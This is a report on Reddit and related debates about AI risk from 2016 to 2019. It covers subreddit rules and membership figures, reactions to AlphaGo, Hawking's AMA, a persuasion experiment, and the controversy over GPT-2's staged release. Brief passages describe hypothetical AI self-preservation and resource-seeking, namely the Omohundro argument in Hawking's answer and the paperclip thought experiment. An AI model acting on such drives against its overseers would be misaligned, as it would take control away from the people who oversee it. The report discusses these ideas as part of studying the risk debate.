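# AI risk on Reddit from AlphaGo to ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

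## The five subreddits, their rules and their size

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe or escape human control. People argued about it on the discussion website Reddit, mostly in a few forums whose members ranged from the deeply worried to engineers with little patience for the subject. This report covers the period from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Two earlier OpenAI language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, also set off new arguments. Job losses and machine-written spam are separate worries, though they came up in some of the same debates.

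Reddit consists of subreddits, single-subject forums with names of the form r/Name. Users have been able to start their own since early 2008, when the company began testing the feature, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *29 posts tagged “reddit”*. Members post links or text and comment underneath. Readers vote each post and comment up or down, and the resulting score, karma, affects how prominently Reddit shows it. Volunteer moderators set the rules, remove what breaks them and maintain the sidebar, the text beside the posts that gives a forum's purpose, rules and recommended reading. Reddit's policy text describes the rules as the explicit influence on a community's culture and the votes as an implicit one. Both make it harder to infer opinion from a forum, because moderators can delete a view and voters can push one to the bottom of the page even if it breaks no rule.

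### What each forum was for

Of the five subreddits, only r/ControlProblem is devoted to AI risk. It is named after the control problem, also known as the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people acts in their interest. In the sidebar, the moderators ask, "How do we ensure future advanced AI will be beneficial to humanity?", and warn that human extinction could be the default outcome if nobody finds an answer. They also write that experts agree on the importance of the problem, a claim many readers of r/MachineLearning would not have accepted. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on an AI that neither hates nor loves people but has other uses for their atoms. They also quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls anyone who thinks real AI researchers reject safety research "just empirically wrong".

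Under the first rule, newcomers must read at least one introductory text before they post. The rule is aimed mainly at posts that offer a solution to the control problem and posts "dismissing it as a non-issue", and the moderators say that neither is welcome. Excluding newcomers' solutions presumably spares regular members from seeing the same first ideas every week. The ban on dismissal has a larger effect, because members can debate how to control a superhuman AI but cannot submit a post arguing that there is no need to.

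It is unclear how strictly the moderators applied this rule. In late 2024 the front page carried a post whose writer found it plausible that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can) would turn out aligned by default, and asked what the argument was missing. That comes close to dismissal, though it was framed as a question. The rule also mentions only posts, so sceptics may still have been able to object in the comments. Even so, a shortage of sceptical posts on r/ControlProblem is poor evidence that its readers agreed with each other.

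The wording also dates from after the start of the period, because the sidebar recommends the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research that opened under that name on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. People who came to r/ControlProblem after AlphaGo's victory may have found a different rule or no rule at all. The subreddit's founding date is also unclear.

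Alexander's readers gathered on r/slatestarcodex, the companion forum to his blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, launched the blog in February 2013 to write about cognition, politics and medicine, and he regularly returned to AI and the case for safety research. In *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019), he recalled that a reader had started the forum "several years ago". The subreddit's culture war thread had by then run for about three years, so the subreddit must have started between 2013 and early 2016. Alexander was an honorary moderator and left the daily work to six volunteers. In *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes him as little more than a figurehead there.

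The sidebar of r/slatestarcodex is mostly about manners. A comment should be at least two of true, necessary and kind. Members should describe opposing views in terms their holders would recognise, and bring more evidence for more inflammatory claims. Discussions of race, gender and Donald Trump strained these rules. The moderators confined such subjects to a single "culture war" thread, which grew to thousands of comments a week and left most of the subreddit to cognitive science, medicine and other calmer subjects. After people harassed and threatened Alexander over the thread, he asked the moderators to close it, and it moved to a new subreddit, r/TheMotte. He does not list AI among the subjects confined to the thread. The subreddit thus had readers who already knew about AI risk from the blog and a habit of long, civil argument, but no commitment to the view that AI was dangerous.

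Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) gives a rough picture of those readers, though it covers the blog's audience and not the subreddit's. About 5,500 people replied, with a mean age of 30.6. One question was how much they worried about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, and the first person to comment on the results was surprised by "the middling results on AI risk". This is only one reader's impression, but it is some evidence against assuming that the whole audience was convinced of the threat.

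r/singularity has much the same premise as r/ControlProblem, but its mood is more hopeful. The singularity is a hypothetical time when AI exceeds human intelligence and change becomes hard to predict. In the sidebar, the moderators trace the word to the mathematician John von Neumann and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and give two forecasts, around 2045 from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and some time before 2030 from Vinge. They say the community expects superintelligence in the near future and believes that "deliberate action ought to be taken" so that it benefits humanity. But the rules only ask members to stay on topic, be respectful and not advertise, and encourage them to start discussions. Members don't have to read anything first or hold any particular position, so a newcomer could call the danger nonsense or look forward to being ruled by machines without breaking the rules.

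People who built AI systems, or wanted to, went to r/MachineLearning. The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, describes it as a place "to discuss all things Machine Learning". The moderators define its scope more narrowly in a line that appears in the Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*. They send beginners to r/MLQuestions or r/learnmachinelearning, requests for career advice elsewhere, and talk of AGI to r/singularity.

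*Trend Estimation on Social Media* (Møller, Nielbo and colleagues, 2019), an Aarhus University report for a European Union project, provides the best evidence on who posted to r/MachineLearning. Møller and colleagues trained a small neural network on the subreddit's post titles to learn which words appear near each other, then used the results to map related terms. One map linked the technical vocabulary of neural networks to a cluster about competitions and prizes. Another had clusters for hardware, software libraries and classes of problem, all linked to the word "tutorial". Møller and colleagues concluded that the members included do-it-yourself enthusiasts as well as professional developers. This matters when people cite r/MachineLearning as expert opinion, because a good part of those voting there were still learning the field.

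The same researchers measured whether new subjects lasted. They reduced each post title to a mixture of topics and calculated how much it differed from titles in the three days before (novelty) and the three days after (transience). Resonance is novelty minus transience, so it is high when something new arrives and stays. For r/MachineLearning the slope of resonance against novelty was 0.8, and the researchers treat anything above 0.77 as a sign that new subjects tend to last in a forum. This doesn't show whether arguments about AI risk lasted there. Neither map has a cluster for AI risk, though titles alone would miss arguments in the comments.

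The youngest of the five, r/mlscaling, was created after GPT-3. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen's page *ML Scaling Subreddit* gives its subject as AI "involving big numbers", meaning billions of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network) and enormous computing power. Most research is far smaller, and the page compares the large kind to high-energy physics, with its big investments and consortia. The subreddit's focus reflects the scaling hypothesis, the claim that neural networks gain new and more general abilities mainly by being made larger and trained on more data with more computing power. The listed topics range from why such models work to who will pay for them, and end with "What global consequences will there be?" AI risk can fit under that question, as one of several consequences of size. No survey describes the readers, but the stated purpose suggests they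 followed the research closely.

### Posts and members

Møller and colleagues counted the posts on subreddits whose descriptions overlapped most with a list of AI terms. The figures for membership growth come mainly from two pages in the Hive Index, a community directory. One is its page on r/MachineLearning and the other is *About r/singularity*. For comparison, the table adds the broader forums r/artificial, about AI in general, and r/Futurology, about the future in general.

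| Subreddit | Posts counted by 2019 | Members gained in 2016 | Members gained in 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r/ControlProblem | 1,582 | no figure | no figure |
| r/artificial | 20,607 | no figure | no figure |
| r/MachineLearning | 66,858 | 34,000 | 686,000 |
| r/Futurology | 190,990 | no figure | no figure |
| r/singularity | no figure | 5,000 | 33,000 |

r/ControlProblem, the forum that took AI risk most seriously, was tiny. For every post there, r/artificial had about 13, r/MachineLearning 42 and r/Futurology 121. But a larger forum need not discuss risk more, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the 66,858 posts on r/MachineLearning touched on it. If only one in 42 did, r/MachineLearning had about as many posts on AI risk as r/ControlProblem had posts in total. r/singularity may be absent only because the Aarhus search terms included "neural network" and "facial recognition"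 but nothing about AGI, superintelligence or risk.

The futurist forum r/singularity gained about 5,000 members a year in 2015, 2016 and 2017, so AlphaGo had no visible effect on its growth. The yearly gain then rose to 8,000 in 2018, 17,000 in 2019, 33,000 in 2020 and 42,000 in 2021. On the technical forum r/MachineLearning, the yearly gain was already rising in 2016 and tripled the next year, from 34,000 to 106,000. Adding up the yearly gains shows that r/MachineLearning had about three times as many members as r/singularity at the end of 2016 and nearly eighteen times as many at the end of 2020.

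These figures are gains, not totals, since their sums roughly match the current membership counts. The entries for r/singularity add up to about 4.1 million, and the Hive Index lists roughly 4.0 million members at present. For r/MachineLearning, the sum is 3.07 million, against 3.1 million. The series is also consistent with earlier counts. A copy of the r/singularity page from April 2024 shows 2,264,966 subscribers, close to what the series implies for that month. AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning*, a consultancy's page and not a strong source, cites a Reddit filing for 2.8 million members in December 2023, and the series gives 2.84 million.

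The checks also show that the series has no entry for r/singularity in 2022 or for r/MachineLearning in 2021 and 2022, yet the totals come out right without them. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 entries include new members from the missing years. If so, the 1.6 million new members of r/singularity under "2023" include everyone who joined in 2022, and the series can't show how many joined before ChatGPT's release.

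The only surviving subscriber counts for the smaller forums date from late 2024, well after the period. r/slatestarcodex had 66,740 subscribers, r/ControlProblem had 21,816, and a copy of */r/mlscaling* lists 11,583. Popular subreddits tend to keep adding subscribers, so the earlier counts were probably lower.

Subscriber counts include many people who may no longer read a forum, since those who lose interest seldom unsubscribe. Reddit as a whole was also growing, which raised the counts of most forums whatever their subject. On r/videos, commenting declined while the subscriber count kept rising. The people who write are also few, and not always typical. In the 2017 survey of Slate Star Codex readers, only 99 of 5,335 people commented on the blog once a week or more. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), people who never commented averaged 4.5 and the 45 most frequent commenters averaged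 6.3. That gap concerns politics, and the group is small, but a few dozen persistent people can give a forum its reputation, and something similar could hold for opinions about AI on any of these subreddits.

### What survives of the threads

Reading the threads themselves would settle much of this, but they have become hard to reach. In mid-2024 Reddit changed the file that instructs web crawlers so that it excluded all of them. Google's search engine still worked on the site, which Willison thought was probably because of Google's deal to license Reddit's content for AI training. In August 2025 Reddit decided to block most crawling by the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine keeps copies of old web pages. The new policy lets the Archive record Reddit's homepage but no individual posts, comments or user profiles. Reddit's stated reason was that AI firms had been taking its content from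 the Archive. A 2016 thread that nobody had saved to the Wayback Machine by then will probably never be added.

Private copies fill a few of the gaps. Gwern Branwen's website has a copy of a discussion of GPT-3 and its expected successor that opens with a comment from the user jadecitrusmint. The copy preserves user names, scores and the order of replies, but not the date or the name of the subreddit. Two comments are missing. One of them had eleven replies, several of which remain without the argument they were answering.

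## AlphaGo and the question of how fast AI was moving, 2016 to 2018

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in four of five games of Go in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Until a few months earlier, most AI researchers would have said such a win was about a decade away, according to Conn's *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

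Go has more possible sequences of moves than there are atoms in the universe. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach, but researchers assumed this would work poorly in Go. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Conn that researchers had expected a program would need to break the board into parts, as human players do, analyze each part, and combine the results. Research on Go programs had been stuck for years.

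AlphaGo learned from games between strong human players and then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo’s win could mean*, from playing itself millions of times. The resulting neural networks picked out promising moves and judged positions, which made the search for a move manageable. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The result became public on 28 January 2016 with a paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described the algorithms as a very good combination of known techniques, with no genuinely novel insight.

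### A sudden jump or a narrow win

It wasn't clear whether the age of the techniques was reassuring. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Conn that fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed. In Le Roux's *Rise of the Machines* (2016), an article for the news agency AFP, Russell said the faster progress made the long-term outcome a more urgent question. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason in the same article to speak of fears and looked forward to uses in health and space exploration.

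Before the match, Yudkowsky already saw AlphaGo as a sign that little time remained. He said that neither the chess computer Deep Blue nor robotic cars had been such a sign, in a remark that user-inactivated, a member of the discussion site Hubski, reposted in January 2016. He gave his reasons at length in a Facebook post, which the Future of Life Institute republished on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). His main argument was about the speed of progress. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to apparently outclassing Lee in five months, after a company with a promising method put a great deal of research and computing power behind it. He thought something similar could happen later with a more general algorithm. The researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had just gone from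 its first settler to overpopulation in five months.

He also thought the match supported his side of an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms that traded components, while Yudkowsky expected one group with a big insight to leap ahead. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any company that sold Go programs and had used few of the refinements in the best open-source programs, though it reused their main search method, Monte Carlo tree search.

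Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that human ability spans a narrow band, which an improving program would pass through quickly. DeepMind had set the match date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if AlphaGo had been almost exactly as good as Lee that day. During the first game, Yudkowsky tweeted that a 3–2 score for either side would surprise him most. He put the time when programs were about as good as the best human players at "a week in late January".

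Expert commentators had thought the early games were close. Yudkowsky suspected that they were misreading the board, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin. He didn't think the program was hiding its strength, since it probably had no model of human opponents. But he thought the games illustrated how people facing something smarter may not notice they are losing until the end.

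Then Lee won the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note calling his post "at least partially invalidated" and conceding that programs might stay partly superhuman but still beatable for longer than he had thought. He now described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, disagreed and thought the loss showed that AlphaGo was "somewhat better than Lee Sedol, but not a lot better".

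The score fits the commenter's view fairly well, though five games is a very small sample. If the players had been equal and the games independent, AlphaGo would have won exactly four games in about one match out of six. If it could beat Lee 99 times in 100, a 4–1 score would occur in only about one match out of twenty. The score is most likely for a player who wins four games in five, a clear but not overwhelming advantage. This doesn't affect the point about pace, since few researchers had expected a program to be even Lee's equal in 2016.

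Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued for calm in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, published in Scientific American on 18 March. He conceded that machines will probably replace people at any well-defined task, because a device with no irrelevant abilities will outdo a generalist. For example, a hoe digs up roots better than a handaxe but is worse at cutting wood. The best chess program would already beat the best human player in about 76% of games, and Go seemed to be going the same way. But he thought people would remain valuable, because human intelligence keeps extending itself and changing what counts as success.

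Littman's argument about specialisation is a good reason not to fear AlphaGo, but Yudkowsky was worried about a jump of the same size in a system with much broader abilities, not about AlphaGo itself. The argument doesn't settle whether anyone could build such a system, or how much warning there would be.

John Langford of Microsoft Research was more direct about the technical limits. His post *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* calls some of the press coverage "giddy overstatement". Researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search was unusually effective in Go, so he thought it unclear whether AlphaGo's approach would work even in board games less suited to that search. The approach did work in chess, where DeepMind's later program AlphaZero beat the leading program, Stockfish. That answers the doubt about board games, but chess is as well defined as Go, so the win isn't evidence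 about messier tasks.

### What Reddit's readers asked

No copies of threads about the match have turned up from r/ControlProblem, r/slatestarcodex, r/singularity or r/MachineLearning. The closest substitute is *AlphaGo*, a January 2016 thread on LessWrong, a separate forum that Yudkowsky founded. Even there, commenters disagreed. One argued that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for the rest of thought, so programs that were good at both vision and Go suggested that superhuman ability at almost everything was getting close. Another replied that people could have reasoned the same way when programs won at draughts or chess, and that humans can learn from a single example, which neural networks could not. A long comment called AlphaGo a big deal for Go but not for AGI, because Go involves no chance and both players can see the whole board. Similar arguments probably took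 place on Reddit, but the LessWrong thread can't show who made them there or how people voted.

Reddit's "Ask Me Anything" sessions, or AMAs, in which a guest answers readers' questions, provide better evidence. The physicist Stephen Hawking's began on 27 July 2015 on r/science, a general science forum. Fortune (2015) announced its topic as an open letter on AI, drafted by the Future of Life Institute and signed by Hawking. Hawking's disability made a live session impractical, so readers posted questions and voted on them, and he chose which to answer. The moderators' introduction, in *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), calls the arrangement "a bit of an experiment". According to KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*, readers asked more than 9,000 questions in a week, which made it the third-largest AMA up to then, and Hawking answered 11 of them in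 October.

The physicist Max Tegmark reprinted six of the exchanges about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), and several of the questions were sceptical. A teacher of AI courses said the media overstated the danger, and that the real trouble was code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking largely agreed about the media. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, and compared people to ants whose hill is where someone is building a dam. A recent graduate in AI asked whether the warning was about current systems or the distant future. Hawking said the future, but added that researchers disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive and that the safety work might take decades, so it should start now.

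A biologist raised a stronger objection, asking why AI systems would want to take over when they hadn't been through the evolutionary selection that makes living things compete for resources. Hawking accepted the premise and replied with an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Surviving and having more resources will usually help an AI achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek both. He gave another reader the same answer almost word for word.

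Another question was about job losses, which Hawking treated as a problem of how societies share wealth. The six questions show that some readers were raising informed objections to AI risk months before AlphaGo played Lee. They are not a representative sample of opinion on Reddit, because Hawking picked them from thousands and may have favoured sceptical questions, which give a good opening for a reply.

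In January 2016, about two months before the match, seven members of the newly founded OpenAI answered questions on r/MachineLearning. Futurism published an edited selection. A user called \_AndrewB\_ asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics team or rely on its researchers' judgement. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, said that Elon Musk and Sam Altman were the beginnings of an ethics committee, and that the control problem would be important to solve at some point on the way to very capable AI. His example was a robot whose reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour) is a large neural network, which would make it hard to predict what the robot would try to do. He said no one could build such a robot yet, but he wanted machine learning researchers to take these questions seriously even if the problems seemed decades away.

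Another reader wrote that AI could become very dangerous in "a decade or three", through misuse or accidents, and asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, replied that openness was a tactic and that the fixed goal was to benefit humanity. He said OpenAI would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled.

The question most relevant to speed was whether a researcher could produce AGI within weeks if a genie supplied a graphics card from 2050 or 2100. Andrej Karpathy thought not, because progress depended on data and algorithms as well as computing power. He said a much faster chip would mainly let him finish his existing experiments sooner. Even with thousands of robots collecting data, researchers wouldn't know what software to run on them or what goal to give it. "So in other words we're quite far," he concluded.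 Karpathy and Sutskever could both be right, since a problem can be far off and still deserve early work. Futurism's selection doesn't include the scores, so it is unclear which answer r/MachineLearning preferred.

The AlphaGo team held its own session on r/MachineLearning in October 2017. DeepMind (2017) had announced AlphaGo Zero on the 18th, a stronger version that learned without human games, and suggested similar techniques might help with protein folding or the search for new materials. A photograph in the Chess.com article *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* shows the researchers David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser before a Reddit AMA. No outside account seems to record whether anyone asked them about risk.

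### What Scott Alexander's readers doubted

Members of r/slatestarcodex got much of their material on AI risk from Alexander's posts. In September 2016, six months after the match, he invited his blog's readers to help test whether essays on AI risk change minds, and he especially wanted people who thought the idea was stupid. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports the outcome.

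The last digit of each participant's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were arguments for worrying about AI, including a popular piece from the website Wait But Why and a draft by Alexander. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays. Seventy percent of the participants said they finished their essay. On a scale from 1 to 10, their overall concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on average. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in effect, but their readers ended up significantly more concerned than those who read the placebo. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

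Participants also rated how likely they found the separate steps of the argument, again from 1 to 10.

| Step | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 1 year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
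| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Participants gave the lowest rating to a rapid jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had made easier to imagine. They were more willing to believe that a hostile superintelligence would win than that it would arrive quickly. Alexander found this fairly encouraging for his side, because the case for worry doesn't strictly need a fast jump or an early date.

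The effect may be smaller than it looks. One commenter pointed out that participants could tell when an essay was trying to persuade them, and might have raised their ratings out of politeness to a blogger they liked. Alexander had given only half of them a questionnaire beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier rating to raise. Both halves responded alike, but that doesn't rule out politeness. Another commenter noted that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. If the people who dropped out were less convinced than those who stayed, the effect faded more than the follow-up suggests. Only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate, so the experiment is weak evidence about how complete newcomers would respond.

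Speed also came up in the 440 comments under the invitation, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016). These comments were on the blog, not Reddit. Many concerned a standard thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them. A reader called Loquat asked how a program for running a factory would work out that it should steal, hack and manipulate people, and do it all before anyone noticed. Another reader, Peter, who worked in machine learning, wrote that neural networks were learning for themselves much of what specialists used to program by hand, although AlphaGo still contained a little hand-coded knowledge of Go.

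Alexander returned to the question of speed in August 2017 with the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He began with Yudkowsky's claim that people wrongly picture the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee as similar to the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein. Measured by neurons or by the evolution required, the gap between the two people is trivial compared with the gap between the two animals. An AI that improved steadily on such a scale would go from ordinary human ability to Einstein's almost at once.

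The history of game programs suggests that AI moves through the range of human ability more slowly. In AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, from 2015, the researcher Katja Grace found that this had taken decades in chess and about two decades in backgammon, with a similarly gradual rise in Go. AlphaGo doesn't really contradict this, because the five months between its wins over a European champion and one of the best players in the world covered only the last stretch. Go programs had already spent many years getting from beginner to professional level.

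## GPT-2 and the doubts of r/MachineLearning, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and it became the next system after AlphaGo to cause a large public argument. AlphaGo could only play Go, but GPT-2 worked with ordinary language, and people could see at once how someone might misuse it. GPT-2 was a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word from the words before it. It wrote by adding a predicted word to the text and repeating the step, so it could extend a user's sentence into a page.

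According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the original GPT, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI had not trained it for particular tasks, but it could answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though much less well than specialised systems. In the technical paper, Radford (2019) suspected that AI systems generalised poorly largely because researchers trained each one on a single task and a single kind of data. GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

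Reddit's voters had unknowingly helped to choose GPT-2's training text. To keep out junk, OpenAI used only web pages from Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma. It took the votes as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, whether educational or just funny. The text came from about 8 million linked pages, although The Next Web reported that the researchers had used millions of Reddit posts. Interesting pages aren't necessarily accurate or decent. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, a commenter replying to latkes (2019) on the discussion site MetaFilter thought Donald Trump's tweets were far from the worst things linked on Reddit with more than 3 karma.

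### What OpenAI held back

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published the paper, a small model and the code for producing text with it. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, saying it feared people would use them for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers would be able to build their own copy, but it wanted to limit who could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

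In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model first to watch for misuse before releasing the largest. It released the largest on 5 November (Synced, 2019). The credibility scores below come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated text from three of the models.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
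| February | 124 million | 8% | no figure |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The full model was twice the size of the one before it, but its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher, which OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing it. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is reassuring about the smaller models but is weaker evidence about the full one, which OpenAI had until then shared only with selected partners.

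Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 10 of 1,000 comments on a forum are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine comments, it will catch nine or ten of the fakes and wrongly flag about 50 comments by real people.

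### The case against the decision

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". Howard co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai and had helped develop some of the methods behind such models.

Reddit's part in the reaction is harder to measure. No copies of r/MachineLearning's threads on the announcement or the final release have turned up, so it is unclear which arguments its members voted to the top. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, reproduced a satirical Reddit post with the caption "Classic Reddit snark". The post shows that some people ridiculed the decision, but not how many agreed or why. The objections survive mainly in what researchers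 and engineers wrote elsewhere. Many of the forum's members did similar work, though its hobbyists may have voted differently.

One common complaint was that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread found it "somewhat depressing that there’s no big new idea". Another quoted a blog post's description of the work as "science-as-usual", a step that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two. Howard agreed that the algorithms were not a leap but thought the academics had missed the point. He said that every layperson he had talked to was amazed, and that in the history of technology the hard part has usually been showing that something can be done at all.

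The Gradient's second article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, gave a more technical answer. He compared models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 and the previous best model 18.3. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous best 99, while people score between 1 and 2. Critics could cite the first improvement, of about 4%, and defenders the second, which was more than tenfold. The WikiText result is more impressive than it looks because the earlier model had trained specifically on that collection, although a small part of the collection also overlapped with GPT-2's training text.

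Hugh Zhang, who wrote the magazine's first article, doubted that the output was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's best-known sample, scientists discover English-speaking unicorns, which have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Zhang suspected that the odd prompt hid other mistakes that would stand out in a normal news story. But he corrected part of his case after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him he had linked to the wrong page of samples. The unselected samples were much closer in quality to the chosen ones than he had thought.

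Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had got early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote in a tweet reprinted by The Next Web. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to critics that part of the idea was to have this conversation. He thought there were good questions about how to assess the risks of a system whose abilities people can discover only by testing it, and who should assess them.

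OpenAI later said it was concerned about text generators in general, not GPT-2 in particular, but The Next Web noted that the email to journalists had combined the two subjects, and many headlines then presented GPT-2 itself as too dangerous to release. The EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on withholding the model but thought the release strategy "could have been much better". Robert Munro, a machine learning specialist, wrote in Towards Data Science's *Should I Open-Source My Model?* that OpenAI should have studied whether anyone could detect the fake text and released models in many languages to counter the bias towards English. By late February, Munro and other critics were debating OpenAI staff on a live panel, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

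Opinion on OpenAI's motives remains split. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model in 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) called the withholding of GPT-2 "caution born out of ignorance", while the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, cited it as an earlier case of the same publicity routine. Gardner's complaint about access doesn't depend on the motive. OpenAI could have invited some outside researchers to test the claims of danger before the headlines appeared, without publishing anything.

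Zhang's broader objection was about replication. He argued that researchers need to be able to check extraordinary claims, and that AI had moved fast because people could build on each other's code. He feared other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He also argued that public awareness protects people from deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, though not from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, so on this view OpenAI could protect the public better by making GPT-2 familiar than by withholding it.

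Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mostly inform each other in words and use pictures as support. He argued that people could cope with distrusting photographs, but that distrusting all written comments would change the internet. The ways to adapt that he considered included verifying every user, which would end anonymity, and listening only to people one already trusted, which would deepen echo chambers. He said Reddit would be "basically flooded" with realistic, biased posts if a complete text generator became public. He suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract for research. OpenAI did something similar, sharing the full model with four research organisations and publishing about 250,000 samples of output for each model and setting.

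That arrangement didn't help researchers outside the chosen institutions. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open-source version of GPT-2, said that large language models were the best available tools for spotting text generated by the same models. He argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding them therefore slowed defences more than it slowed copying.

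The last main objection was that others would soon build similar models anyway, and Howard estimated what that would cost. OpenAI had trained the first GPT on eight graphics processors in a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for about $20,000, plus the cost of collecting data and fixing mistakes. A government that wanted to spread disinformation could easily pay this, but many small organisations that might work on defences could not.

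Howard still saw a benefit in the delay. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and he didn't want AI researchers to abandon that custom. He thought others would need at least a couple of months to copy the model. He wrote "Frankly, I don’t know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

The delay turned out somewhat longer. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. But when OpenAI wrote its August update, nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, and two other developers, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had chosen to hold back their own larger models. Others had built such models, as predicted, but not all of them published immediately. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told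 MIT Technology Review that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, though it might be useful as a precedent.

### Doubts that AI could escape control

The harms on OpenAI's list all involved people using GPT-2 to deceive or abuse others. None required the model to pursue a goal of its own, so someone could find the decision absurd and still worry about AGI, or support it and think AI would never escape human control. Zelikman defended the decision but conceded that "we’re not talking about Skynet", the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

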